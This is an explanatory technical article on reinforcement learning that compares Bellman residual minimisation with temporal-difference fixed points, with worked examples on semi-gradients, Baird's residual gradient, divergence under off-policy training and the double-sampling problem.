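# Bellman residual minimisation and temporal-difference fixed points as targets for value learning

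## What are the two targets that value learning can aim at?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, numbers it receives in response to its actions. Much of the field depends on value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from each situation in the long run. There are two standard targets for learning a value function. Bellman residual minimisation looks for the estimate with the smallest squared error in the Bellman equation, a consistency condition that the true values satisfy exactly. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts its estimate after each step of experience and can settle only at a TD fixed point, an estimate at which the adjustments average to zero.

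The two answers are the same when a program stores a separate number for every situation. They generally differ when it has to approximate, as it does in nearly every problem of practical size. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, credit Schweitzer and Seidmann with proposing the squared Bellman error as an objective in 1985. Richard Sutton introduced TD learning in 1988, and it and its relatives have been used far more since. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, say residual minimisation has been neglected because it is often less efficient in practice and harder to extend to learning without a model of the environment. They still think it is worth studying, mainly because it converges more reliably with approximate values.

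### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent (the learner and decision-maker) picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In most work on the two targets, the policy is fixed and the task is only to evaluate it, so the notation can leave out actions. It then needs only a vector r, which holds the expected reward in each state, and a matrix P of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state.

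A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives one step later is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value v(s) of a state s is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from s onwards.

Sutton and Barto's example is a five-by-five grid on which the agent moves at random, with γ = 0.9. One square gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a square at the edge of the grid. The first square's value is only 8.8, because the agent then tends to bump into the edge, and each bump gives a reward of −1.

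Values in neighbouring states constrain each other. The value of a state must equal the expected reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

v = r + γPv

The Bellman equation is v = r + γPv. In the grid, the centre square has value 0.7, and its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Moves between these squares give zero reward, so the centre's value should be 0.9 times the neighbours' average of 0.75, which is 0.675, or 0.7 after rounding. If we write L for I − γP, where I is the identity matrix, the equation becomes Lv = r.

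The Bellman operator T applies the right-hand side of this equation to any vector of values v, giving Tv = r + γPv. The true value function is the only fixed point of T, meaning the only vector that T leaves unchanged. This follows from a property called contraction. As Jiang and Xie (2025) state in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, applying T to two value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size. If T had two fixed points, it would have to both preserve and shrink the gap between them, which is impossible. Contraction also means that the true value function can be calculated by applying T repeatedly to any initial guess, because the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size each time.

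### Why values need approximation

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving the Bellman equation for best play would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Small problems can also grow quickly. In *Policy Evaluation with Temporal Differences* (Dann, Neumann and Peters, 2014), a 15 by 15 grid needs 225 values, but adding nine other moving objects raises the number of states to 225¹⁰, roughly 3 × 10²³.

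The common remedy is to describe each state by a short list of numbers, its features. For a mobile robot these might be its location, its remaining battery power and its recent sonar readings. The estimated value is then a weighted sum of the features. If Φ is the matrix with one row of features per state, and w is the vector of weights, the approximate value function is

v̂ = Φw

There are far fewer weights than states, so changing one weight changes the estimates for many states. This lets experience in one state inform the estimate in another, but making one state's estimate more accurate usually makes some other state's less accurate. Storing a separate value for each state, called the tabular case, is the special case in which Φ is the identity matrix. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more complicated function, but most of the exact results concern weighted sums.

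Since the estimates cannot all be right, someone has to decide which states matter most. A weighting ξ gives each state a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. On-policy weighting follows how often the evaluated policy visits each state; any other weighting is off-policy. The overall size of a vector of errors x is then its weighted norm ‖x‖ξ, defined by

‖x‖ξ² = Σ ξ(s) x(s)²

where the sum runs over states. (The ξ after the bars is a label for the weighting and does not multiply anything.) In matrix form this is x′Ξx, where Ξ is the diagonal matrix of the weights and the prime marks a transpose.

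The projection Π maps any value function to the closest one that the features can represent, with distance measured in the weighted norm. It is a weighted least-squares regression on the features, given by Π = Φ(Φ′ΞΦ)⁻¹Φ′Ξ. If the only feature is a constant, so that all states share one value, Π replaces every entry with the weighted average.

### Four measures of error

The obvious way to judge an estimated value function v̂ is by its mean squared value error, ‖v̂ − v‖ξ², which measures its distance from the true values v. The representable function that minimises this error is Πv, the projection of v. Sutton and Barto have some doubts about this measure, because the ultimate purpose of learning values is to find a better policy, and the most accurate values need not be the most useful for that. In practice, v is unknown. An agent can estimate it with the Monte Carlo method, which runs the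 policy many times and averages the total rewards, but the randomness of every step adds up in those totals, so the averages converge slowly.

The other three measures avoid long runs by looking one step ahead and using v̂ itself to stand in for everything after that step. Their basic ingredient is the TD error. For one observed transition from state s to state s′ it is

δ = reward + γv̂(s′) − v̂(s)

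A positive TD error means the step turned out better than v̂(s) predicted. The mean squared TD error is the average of δ² over states, weighted by ξ, and over the random transitions out of each state.

The Bellman error, or Bellman residual, at a state is the expected TD error there. The errors at all states form the vector Tv̂ − v̂, which measures how far v̂ is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The squared weighted norm of this vector, ‖Tv̂ − v̂‖ξ², is the mean squared Bellman error.

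These two measures differ only in whether the TD error is squared before or after it is averaged over next states. Suppose the TD error at some state is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The Bellman error there is zero, so the state adds nothing to the mean squared Bellman error, but its average squared TD error is 1. In general, the gap at each state is the variance of the TD error, which is zero when rewards and transitions are deterministic. Because this variance depends on v̂, the two measures can have different minima. Sutton and Barto describe minimising the squared TD error as closer to "temporal smoothing than accurate prediction".

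The last measure concerns the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. Applying T to a representable value function usually produces one that the features cannot express. Projecting the result back gives ΠTv̂, and the difference ΠTv̂ − v̂ is the projected Bellman error. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, relates its size to that of the full Bellman error by Pythagoras' theorem:

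‖Tv̂ − v̂‖ξ² = ‖ΠTv̂ − v̂‖ξ² + ‖Tv̂ − ΠTv̂‖ξ²

The final term is the squared distance between Tv̂ and the nearest function that the features can represent. This distance depends on the weights as well as the features, because Tv̂ changes with the weights. The two targets differ only in whether they take that change into account.

### The two targets

Bellman residual minimisation counts both terms. Its target is the representable value function with the smallest mean squared Bellman error:

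choose w to minimise ‖Tv̂ − v̂‖ξ², where v̂ = Φw

The other target ignores the final term and asks for the projected Bellman error to be zero. The TD fixed point is the representable value function that comes back to itself after one application of T and one projection:

v̂ = ΠTv̂

This equation is closely related to the step-by-step updates of TD learning. After each transition, TD learning changes the weights by a small multiple of δ times the features of the state it has just left. The average change is zero when the TD error has no correlation with any feature, or Φ′Ξ(Tv̂ − v̂) = 0. Dann and colleagues note that this condition holds exactly where the projected Bellman error is zero. The Bellman errors at individual states can therefore be large at the TD fixed point, as long as they cancel when weighted by each feature in turn, whereas Bellman residual minimisation squares the error at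 each state, which prevents them from cancelling.

In the tabular case, every value function is representable and Π is the identity. The fixed-point equation v̂ = ΠTv̂ then reduces to v̂ = Tv̂, whose only solution is v. The mean squared Bellman error can also reach zero, and because every state has positive weight, it does so only when v̂ = Tv̂, so its minimiser is also v. Scherrer shows that, even without a full table, both methods find the true values whenever the features can represent them, provided that the TD equation has a unique solution. When the features cannot represent v, no representable value function has zero Bellman error, but there is usually still one with zero projected Bellman error, so the two targets can differ.

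### A two-state example

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2 with reward 0, and state 2 always leads to the end with reward 1. The end has value 0, and γ = 0.9. Working backwards gives v(2) = 1 and v(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

With a separate value for each state, the Bellman errors are 0.9v̂(2) − v̂(1) in state 1 and 1 − v̂(2) in state 2. Both errors are zero only at v̂(1) = 0.9 and v̂(2) = 1, so both targets give the true values.

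Now let the two states share a single value w, with equal weights of one half. (A run that starts in state 1 visits each state once, so these are also the on-policy weights.) The Bellman errors become

- state 1: 0 + 0.9w − w = −0.1w
- state 2: 1 − w

The only feature is a constant, so the TD fixed point is where the average Bellman error is zero:

½(−0.1w) + ½(1 − w) = 0, which gives 1.1w = 1 and w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909

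Bellman residual minimisation looks for the smallest value of ½(0.1w)² + ½(1 − w)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.01w − (1 − w) = 0, so 1.01w = 1 and w = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990

The closest fit to the true values minimises ½(0.9 − w)² + ½(1 − w)², and the answer is the plain average of 0.9 and 1, which is 0.95. Each of the three choices wins on its own measure:

| Shared value w | Bellman error, state 1 | Bellman error, state 2 | Mean squared value error | Mean squared Bellman error | Projected Bellman error, squared |
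|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 (TD fixed point) | −0.091 | 0.091 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0 |
| 0.950 (closest fit) | −0.095 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0058 | 0.0005 |
| 0.990 (smallest Bellman error) | −0.099 | 0.010 | 0.0041 | 0.0050 | 0.0020 |

Transitions here are deterministic, so the mean squared TD error equals the mean squared Bellman error and needs no column of its own.

Residual minimisation pushes w so close to 1 because the error in state 1 has very little influence on the result. Raising w raises the estimate for state 1, but it also raises the discounted value of state 2 against which that estimate is compared. The Bellman error in state 1 therefore changes by only 0.1 for each unit of w, while the error in state 2 changes by a full unit. The derivative multiplies each error by this sensitivity. TD learning instead multiplies each error by the feature, which is 1 in both states, so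 the two errors have equal influence.

Repeatedly applying the operator and then the projection also leads to the fixed point. From w = 0, the operator produces the values 0 and 1, which the projection averages to 0.5. The next round gives 0.45 and 1, which average to 0.725, and the one after gives about 0.826. The sequence approaches 0.909 rather than 0.990.

How far apart the solutions are depends on the discount γ. The TD fixed point is 1/(2 − γ), the smallest Bellman error is at 1/(1 + (1 − γ)²), and the closest fit is (1 + γ)/2. At γ = 0 all three equal 0.5, because only the immediate reward counts and the problem is ordinary regression. As γ approaches 1 all three approach 1, because the true values of the two states become equal and a shared value can represent them. They differ for values of γ in between, and at γ = 0.5 they are about 0.667, exactly 0.8 and exactly 0.75, respectively.

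The two targets can still coincide when the values are approximated. Dann and colleagues give an example, also with two states and one shared value w, in which either state is equally likely to come next whatever the current state. The rewards are −0.8 and 1.2, γ is 0.8, and the true values are 0 and 2, which no shared value can match. The Bellman errors are −0.8 − 0.2w and 1.2 − 0.2w. Their average is zero at w = 1, which is the temporal-difference fixed point. The sum of their squares is also smallest there, and w = 1 is the closest fit to the true values. The targets agree because both errors change at the same rate as w changes, so weighting each error by that rate, as residual minimisation does, gives the same solution.

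### What a learner can be said to aim at

Sutton and Barto formalise an agent's goal as maximising expected cumulative reward, and propose that everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this description. The part of the agent that estimates values has a narrower task. Its target can be specified either as a loss that its updates descend or as the point where its learning converges.

The choice makes little difference in most of machine learning, because training means writing down a loss and reducing it. Jiang and Xie remark that such a consistent, global loss "is what RL is missing". Residual minimisation supplies one, but ordinary TD learning does not, because the values it learns towards change whenever the weights do. Dann and colleagues therefore conclude that TD learning does not perform gradient descent on a well-defined objective.

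With a table, both methods end at 0.9 and 1, so "it is trying to satisfy the Bellman equation" describes either of them well enough. When the states share one value, that description no longer fits TD learning. Although TD errors drive every update, TD learning settles at 0.909, where the mean squared Bellman error is 0.0083 rather than the minimum of 0.0050.

The learner stopped at 0.909, where the projected Bellman error is zero. Dann and colleagues also discuss a different loss, the squared length of the average TD update, which has its minimum at the same point but a different shape everywhere else. We therefore can't tell from the stopping point alone which loss, if any, the learner was descending.

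## Why does temporal-difference learning descend no loss, and what does Baird's method descend?

We can tell which loss a learner was descending from its update rule, but not from where it stops. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces some loss fastest, and an update rule must pass a simple mathematical test to count as gradient descent. TD learning usually fails this test. In *Residual Algorithms*, Baird (1995) proposed the residual gradient, an update that always passes because it descends the gradient of the mean squared Bellman error.

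### The missing half of the gradient

The simplest TD method, TD(0), looks exactly one step ahead. Let x(s) be the list of features of state s, which is one row of Φ, and let α be the step size, a small positive number. After a transition from s to s′ with TD error δ, the update is

w ← w + α δ x(s)

Gradient descent on the squared TD error of the same transition looks similar. The weights enter δ in two places, through the prediction v̂(s) and through the target, reward + γv̂(s′). The derivative of ½δ² is therefore δ(γx(s′) − x(s)), and a step downhill is

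w ← w + α δ (x(s) − γx(s′))

TD(0) leaves out the term −γx(s′) because it treats the target as a constant, even though the target changes with the weights. Sutton and Barto call such an update a semi-gradient and cite Etienne Barnard's 1993 work for the point that it is not true gradient descent.

Modern software makes the omission easy to miss. Programmers usually write TD(0) as a squared-error loss with a stop-gradient around the target. A stop-gradient, SG, is an operator that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) gives the loss in this form:

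½ E[(v̂(s) − SG{reward + γv̂(s′)})²]

This expression evaluates to half the mean squared TD error. But the update doesn't follow the gradient of that value, so the reported "loss" can rise steadily even when every step is tiny.

### The symmetry test

A missing term doesn't yet prove that TD(0) descends nothing, since the update could be the gradient of some other loss. To rule that out, let gᵢ be the average update of weight i, and suppose that g points straight down some smooth loss J, so that gᵢ = −∂J/∂wᵢ. Differentiating again gives

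∂gᵢ/∂wⱼ = −∂²J/∂wⱼ∂wᵢ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of differentiation, so swapping i and j must leave the left-hand side unchanged. The matrix of derivatives of any gradient is therefore symmetric. In a gradient update, a small change to weight 2 must affect the update of weight 1 as much as the same change to weight 1 affects the update of weight 2.

The two-state chain from the previous section, in which state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 to the end, fails this test. With a separate value for each state and equal weights of one half, the average updates are

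- state 1: ½(0.9v̂(2) − v̂(1))
- state 2: ½(1 − v̂(2))

Raising v̂(2) by 1 raises the update of state 1 by 0.45, but raising v̂(1) doesn't change the update of state 2, because the value of state 2 depends only on what comes after it. These two effects would be equal if the updates were the gradient of a loss, so no such loss exists.

If the updates descended a loss J, adding them up along a path would give the total fall in J, which must be zero when the path ends where it started. One such path is a square that starts with both estimates at 0, raises v̂(2) to 1, raises v̂(1) to 1, lowers v̂(2) to 0, and lowers v̂(1) to 0. Its four sides contribute 0.25, 0.20, −0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.45 rather than zero, so the updates descend no loss.

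TD learning still converges to the correct values here. The estimate for state 2 moves to 1 regardless of the estimate for state 1, and then the estimate for state 1 moves to 0.9. So a method can fail the symmetry test without diverging or converging to the wrong values.

In matrix form, the average TD update is Φ′Ξ(r − LΦw), and its matrix of derivatives is −Φ′ΞLΦ. In the tabular case this is −ΞL, which is symmetric only if

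ξ(s)P(s,s′) = ξ(s′)P(s′,s) for every pair of states

That is, transitions from s to s′ must be as frequent as transitions from s′ to s. Most environments have some one-way transitions, which break this condition. The derivative matrix of the single-transition update δx(s) is nearly always asymmetric too. Its entries are xᵢ(s)(γxⱼ(s′) − xⱼ(s)), so it is symmetric only if the features of s′ are a multiple of those of s, or the features of s are all zero. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses this type of argument, assuming that a loss with gradient δx(s) exists and deriving a contradiction.

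TD does descend a loss in the trivial case of a single weight, because a matrix with one entry is always symmetric. When the two states of the chain share one value w, the average update is 0.5 − 0.55w, which descends the loss 0.275(w − 0.909)². This loss is a constant times the squared distance to the TD fixed point. It isn't the mean squared Bellman error, whose minimum is at w = 0.990.

### When TD learning is gradient descent after all

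A policy whose traffic balances in the way just described is called reversible. A random walk on a network of two-way streets is an example. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that with on-policy weighting the average TD(0) update is then exactly a gradient step, even if a neural network computes the values. The loss is

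½[(1 − γ)‖v̂ − v‖ξ² + γ‖v̂ − v‖Dir²]

The first term is the familiar mean squared value error. The other uses the Dirichlet norm, which measures how much a function changes between neighbouring states:

‖f‖Dir² = ½ Σ ξ(s)P(s,s′)(f(s′) − f(s))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. An estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere has no Dirichlet error at all. As γ approaches 1 this term dominates, so TD learning under a reversible policy mostly fits differences between neighbouring values.

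It may seem odd that TD(0) can descend a loss containing the true values v, which it doesn't know. The Bellman equation makes it possible. Let f = v̂ − v. Since Lv = r, the Bellman error r − Lv̂ equals −Lf, and the average TD update is −Φ′ΞLf. Ollivier's loss can be written as ½f′ΞLf, and its gradient has two halves:

½Φ′ΞLf + ½Φ′L′Ξf

When the Markov chain is reversible, ΞL is symmetric, so the two halves of the gradient are equal and TD(0) obtains the full gradient by doubling one of them. Otherwise the halves differ, and computing the other half would require knowing v, or at least sampling transitions backwards from each state to its predecessors.

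The two-state example from Dann and colleagues is reversible, because either state is equally likely to come next. With separate values and γ = 0.8, each state's value affects the other's update with a weight of 0.2. Sutton and Barto's grid is not reversible, because the agent can't step back from the edge to the square that sent it there. Ollivier calls reversibility "quite restrictive" and expects it to hold mainly in navigation problems, where the agent chooses its next state directly and can undo any move.

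For linear features and on-policy weighting, a weaker result holds without reversibility. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, considered nearly the same function, but measured from the TD fixed point v̂* instead of the true values:

(1 − γ)‖v̂ − v̂*‖ξ² + γ‖v̂ − v̂*‖Dir²

The TD update can point in a different direction from the downhill gradient of this function, but Liu and Olshevsky show that its component towards the fixed point is always exactly half that of the downhill gradient. The factor of a half doesn't matter, because the step size can absorb it. TD learning therefore makes progress towards the fixed point in much the same way as gradient descent would, so they could reuse convergence proofs for gradient descent almost word for word.

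*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a more general condition for stability, that y′Jy should be negative for every nonzero vector y, where J is now the matrix of derivatives of the average update. This replaces the requirement in ordinary optimisation that a loss curve upwards. Only the symmetric part of J affects y′Jy, so the two-state chain can fail the symmetry test and still be stable. The condition can fail for two reasons, off-policy weighting and nonlinear approximation.

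Settai (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, describes convergence in the nonlinear case as "poorly understood" and gives the first guarantee that the final weights converge in one such setting, a two-layer network with noise added to the updates, in the limit of very many units. Off-policy weighting can prevent convergence even with linear features.

### How the weights can run off to infinity

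Sutton and Barto start with part of a problem, in which state A always leads to state B with reward 0. Both estimates depend on one weight, with v̂(A) = w and v̂(B) = 2w. Suppose w = 10, γ is almost 1 and α = 0.1. The TD error is then about 10, so the update raises w to about 11. This also raises the estimate for B to about 22, so the next error grows to about 11. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above one half, however small the step size α.

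The weight w can keep growing only because the learner never updates on transitions out of B. If it followed the policy it was evaluating, it would have to leave B each time it arrived there. Updating on those transitions would lower w unless B led to a state with a still higher estimate, and the same would then apply to that state. Off-policy training can skip these updates.

Refitting w by least squares in every round, instead of nudging it, doesn't prevent divergence either. In an example that Sutton and Barto credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, B leads back to itself with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the run ends. Each fit gives A and B equal weight. The learner applies the operator and the projection repeatedly, as in the previous section, where this converged on 0.909. Here each round multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 that factor is 1.13, so w diverges even though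 w = 0 gives exactly the right values.

Baird's star problem has six states. States 1 to 5 all lead to state 6, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The estimates are

- states 1 to 5: v̂(i) = w₀ + 2wᵢ
- state 6: v̂(6) = 2w₀ + w₆

With seven weights for six states, the approximator can represent any values, including the correct ones. TD(0) can still diverge, even though training uses each of the six transitions equally often.

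To see how, let γ = 0.99 and start with every weight at 1 except w₆, which is 10. The outer states then have an estimate of 3 and state 6 has an estimate of 12. The table shows the result of one sweep, which adds up the updates from all six transitions and applies them with α = 0.01. (The last row uses Baird's residual gradient, explained below.)

| | w₀ | w₁ to w₅ | w₆ | Estimate, outer states | Estimate, state 6 | Bellman error, outer states | Mean squared Bellman error |
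|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 8.88 | 65.7 |
| After one TD(0) sweep | 1.44 | 1.18 | 10.00 | 3.80 | 12.88 | 8.96 | 66.9 |
| After one residual-gradient sweep | 0.56 | 1.18 | 9.56 | 2.92 | 10.69 | 7.66 | 48.9 |

TD(0) raised the outer estimates by 0.80, but it raised their target, the discounted estimate for state 6, by 0.87. Five transitions increase the shared weight w₀, and only the transition from state 6 to itself decreases it. That decrease is small because the Bellman error there is only −0.01 times the state's estimate. Since w₀ counts double in state 6, its net increase raises the target faster than the outer estimates.

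Sutton and Barto report that in a seven-state version with γ = 0.99, the weights diverge for any positive step size. They diverge even when every update uses exact expectations, so sampling noise isn't the cause. They converge if only the weighting of the updates is changed to on-policy. In the star problem, a learner following the arrows would reach state 6 after one step and stay there, and every further update would shrink v̂(6).

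"Deadly triad" is Sutton and Barto's name for the combination of function approximation, off-policy training and bootstrapping (using existing estimates in the targets). Giving up bootstrapping would remove the instability this combination can cause, but would also lose much of the speed of TD learning. Baird's method keeps the bootstrapped target and differentiates it.

### The residual gradient

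Let e(s) be the Bellman error at state s. Half the mean squared Bellman error is ½Σ ξ(s)e(s)², and differentiating it in both places where the weights appear gives the update

w ← w + α e(s) (x(s) − γE[x(s′)])

where E[x(s′)] is the average of the features over possible next states. If transitions are deterministic, this is the complete gradient step on ½δ² from the start of this section. (If they are random, an unbiased step needs two independent next states, which the next section explains.) The average updates of the two methods differ in a single factor:

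- TD(0): Φ′Ξ(r − LΦw)
- residual gradient: (LΦ)′Ξ(r − LΦw)

The derivative matrix of the residual gradient is −(LΦ)′ΞLΦ, which is symmetric for any chain, features and weighting. It also satisfies the stability condition, because y′(LΦ)′ΞLΦy is the squared length ‖LΦy‖ξ² and can't be negative. If no feature is redundant, this length is positive for every nonzero y, so the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

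This guarantees convergence, because every sufficiently small step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero, and the loss can't fall below zero. The process therefore can't diverge as TD(0) does. With linear features it reaches the minimum of the mean squared Bellman error. With a neural network it may stop at a local minimum, like any gradient method. In the fragment with estimates w and 2w, each residual-gradient update multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², which is below 1 unless γ is exactly one half. In the star problem, one sweep cuts the mean squared Bellman error from 65.7 to 48.9, mostly by lowering the estimate for state 6.

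The guarantee assumes that the weighting of states stays fixed. Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*, call this "rarely practical", because a learner visits different states as its policy improves, which changes the loss. They therefore differentiate the visiting frequencies as well, so that the update descends the error averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

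### Information flowing the wrong way

Baird's hall problem illustrates a drawback of the complete gradient. The states form a corridor in which each leads to the next, and each has its own weight, so v̂(4) = w₄ and v̂(5) = w₅. Suppose w₄ = 10, w₅ = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the learner moves from state 4 to state 5 with a reward of 0. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

TD(0) lowers w₄ from 10 to 9 and leaves w₅ alone. The residual gradient also lowers w₄ to 9, but it raises w₅ from 0 to 0.9 because that also brings the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together. The error on this transition shrinks from −10 to −9 with TD(0) and to −8.19 with the residual gradient.

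But the change to w₅ does not depend on what follows state 5. The value of a state depends on its future, so evidence should travel from later states to earlier ones. If w₅ was already correct, the update has made it wrong because of a bad estimate in state 4, and later updates have to correct it. This problem comes from the symmetry of the residual gradient. In the two-state chain, v̂(2) affects the TD update of state 1 by 0.45, while v̂(1) has no effect on the update of state 2. The residual gradient makes the influence equal by adding an effect of 0.45 in the other direction.

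Baird acknowledged that the method can be very slow, and later work has found further reasons for this.

### Mixing the two updates

Baird's remedy was to take a weighted average of the TD and residual-gradient updates, giving weight φ to the residual gradient and 1 − φ to TD. (This φ is unrelated to the feature matrix Φ.) For a deterministic transition, the mixture is

w ← w + α δ (x(s) − φγx(s′))

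φ controls how much of the missing term the update includes. At φ = 0 the update is TD(0), and at φ = 1 it is the residual gradient. Baird called this family residual algorithms.

To learn fast, φ should be as small as it can be without losing stability. Let d be the average TD update and g the average residual-gradient update, both as lists of changes to the weights. A small step lowers the mean squared Bellman error if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with g, which means that its dot product with g is positive:

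(1 − φ) d·g + φ g·g > 0

If d·g is positive, TD(0) is already reducing the Bellman error and φ can be 0. If d·g is negative, the condition becomes

φ > −d·g / (g·g − d·g)

At the starting weights in the table, d·g is about −339 and g·g is about 5,403, so φ must exceed roughly 0.06. The required value changes with the weights, so Baird's adaptive method keeps running averages of both updates, uses them to recalculate the smallest safe φ during learning, and adds a small margin.

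In simulations, Baird tried a range of fixed values of φ on both problems, averaging 100 trials for each value. On the star problem, the learning time grew without limit as φ fell to about 0.1034, and the best fixed value was between 0.2 and 0.3. On the hall problem, the best value was 0, which is plain TD learning. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed value on each problem.

The approximator could represent the true values exactly in both problems, so every φ that converged led to the same answer. The simulations therefore compared speed and stability, and they couldn't show what φ does to the solution when the values are only approximate. The two-state chain with one shared value does show it. Setting the average of the mixed update to zero gives

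w = 1/(1.1 − 0.09φ)

This is 0.909 at φ = 0, 0.928 at φ = 0.25, and 0.990 at φ = 1. A programmer who picks a fixed φ for speed therefore also determines which solution the learner reaches. The adaptive method avoids this because its condition requires the mean squared Bellman error to keep falling, which leads to 0.990 in this example.

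## Why does descending the Bellman error need two samples of the next state?

Baird's residual gradient changes the weights by α e(s)(x(s) − γE[x(s′)]), where the Bellman error e(s) is the TD error averaged over the possible next states, and E[x(s′)] is the average of the next state's features. An agent that leaves s sees only one next state. If it uses that sample to estimate both averages, its updates are wrong on average whenever the next state's value is uncertain, and more experience doesn't correct them.

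### Multiplying two averages

In the earlier example, the state's TD error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its Bellman error is 0 but every squared TD error is 1. If we instead multiply the TD errors from two independent draws of the next state, the product is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to 0, the correct squared Bellman error.

Squaring a single draw is the simplest case of a wider problem, which also affects the update α δ (x(s) − γx(s′)), because it uses one next state twice. Leaving out α, its average is

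e(s)(x(s) − γE[x(s′)]) − γ Cov(δ, x(s′))

The first part is the correct residual-gradient update. The covariance measures how much the TD error δ and the next state's features vary together. It is usually nonzero because δ contains v̂(s′), which depends on those features.

We can also describe the mistake as a change of loss. On average, the one-sample update descends the mean squared TD error, which at each state is the squared Bellman error plus a variance:

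E[δ²] = e(s)² + Var(δ)

Once we know s, v̂(s) is fixed, so all the variance comes from the target, reward + γv̂(s′). If the reward doesn't depend on which next state follows, the variance is Var(reward) + γ²Var(v̂(s′)). The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so random rewards of this kind make learning noisier without biasing it. The second term does, so the learner can reduce it by making its estimates for the possible next states more alike, even when their true values differ.

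TD(0) leaves out half of the gradient, so it doesn't need a second sample of the next state. Its average update is e(s)x(s), and the agent already knows x(s) when it leaves s, so e(s) is the only average it has to estimate.

### The A-split example

Paul Werbos noticed the problem in 1990, and Baird warned that using only one sample can move a learner away from values that are already correct. Sutton and Barto give a small example, which they trace to Peter Dayan's 1992 work.

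Every run starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B then ends the run with a reward of 1, and C ends it with a reward of 0. Because every run ends, we can set γ = 1. The true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Each state has its own stored value, so approximation can't cause any error.

Write a, b and c for the three estimates. The one-sample method minimises the squared TD errors of an average run:

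½(b − a)² + ½(c − a)² + ½(1 − b)² + ½(0 − c)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives b = (1 + a)/2, c = a/2 and a = (b + c)/2. The solution is a = 1/2, b = 3/4 and c = 1/4. The estimate for A is correct, but the estimates for B and C are halfway between their true values and the value of A.

Half of all transitions leave A, a quarter leave B and a quarter leave C. With the true values, the TD error is +1/2 or −1/2 on leaving A and zero on leaving B or C, so the mean squared TD error is ½ × ¼ = 1/8. With the one-sample values, every transition has a TD error of +1/4 or −1/4, so the mean squared TD error is 1/16.

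| Values of A, B, C | Mean squared Bellman error | Variance of the target, averaged over states | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1, 0 (true values) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 (one sample used twice) | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

The distorted values introduce a Bellman error of 1/32 but cut the variance by 3/32, so they have the lower total.

Suppose a learner starts with the true values and α = 0.1, and its first run goes through B. The TD error on leaving A is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The one-sample update raises A from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers B from 1 to 0.95. The transition from B to the end then raises B only to 0.955. A first run through C instead would raise C from 0 to 0.05, and the next transition would lower it only to 0.045. For small steps, the upward and downward changes to B balance when its value is 3/4, halfway between A's value of 1/2 and the final reward of 1.

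Suppose the learner draws two independent next states from A, using the first to calculate the TD error and the second for the features in the gradient. The value of B changes only if the second draw is B. The first draw is still equally likely to be B or C, so the TD error is equally likely to be +1/2 or −1/2, and the changes to B average to zero. With a single sample, the TD error is +1/2 whenever the value of B changes.

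### Getting a second draw

A simulator can supply two draws if it can return to an earlier state. The program saves state s, takes a step, records the next state, restores s and takes the step again with fresh random numbers. If the two TD errors are δ₁ and δ₂, then

α δ₁(x(s) − γx(s′₂))

is an unbiased residual-gradient step. The product δ₁δ₂ is also an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. In the A-split example with the true values, this product is +1/4 when the draws match and −1/4 when they differ, so it averages to zero.

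Saleh and Jiang (2019) point out in *Deterministic Bellman Residual Minimization* that a learner can reset the state only in relatively simple simulated environments. A robot, for example, can't return the world to exactly the state it was in a second ago.

The agent can also get the second sample by returning to s and combining the next state from one visit with the next state from another. This works when there are few states and each comes up often. But in a continuous space, as *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (2024) notes, the probability of seeing the same state and action twice is zero. Substituting a nearby state introduces a new error, because its next states may have a different distribution.

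Some methods manage with single draws by fitting a second function to the data, which the next section discusses.

### Deterministic transitions

If a state and action always lead to the same next state, a second sample would repeat the first, so one sample is enough. Baird had hinted at this, and Saleh and Jiang tested it in problems where the agent has to choose actions as well as evaluate them.

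They started from Q-learning, a relative of TD learning that estimates Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Both methods use the squared error

(Q(s,a) − reward − γ max Q(s′,a′))²

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q-learning treats the target as a constant, while Saleh and Jiang's method differentiates it too.

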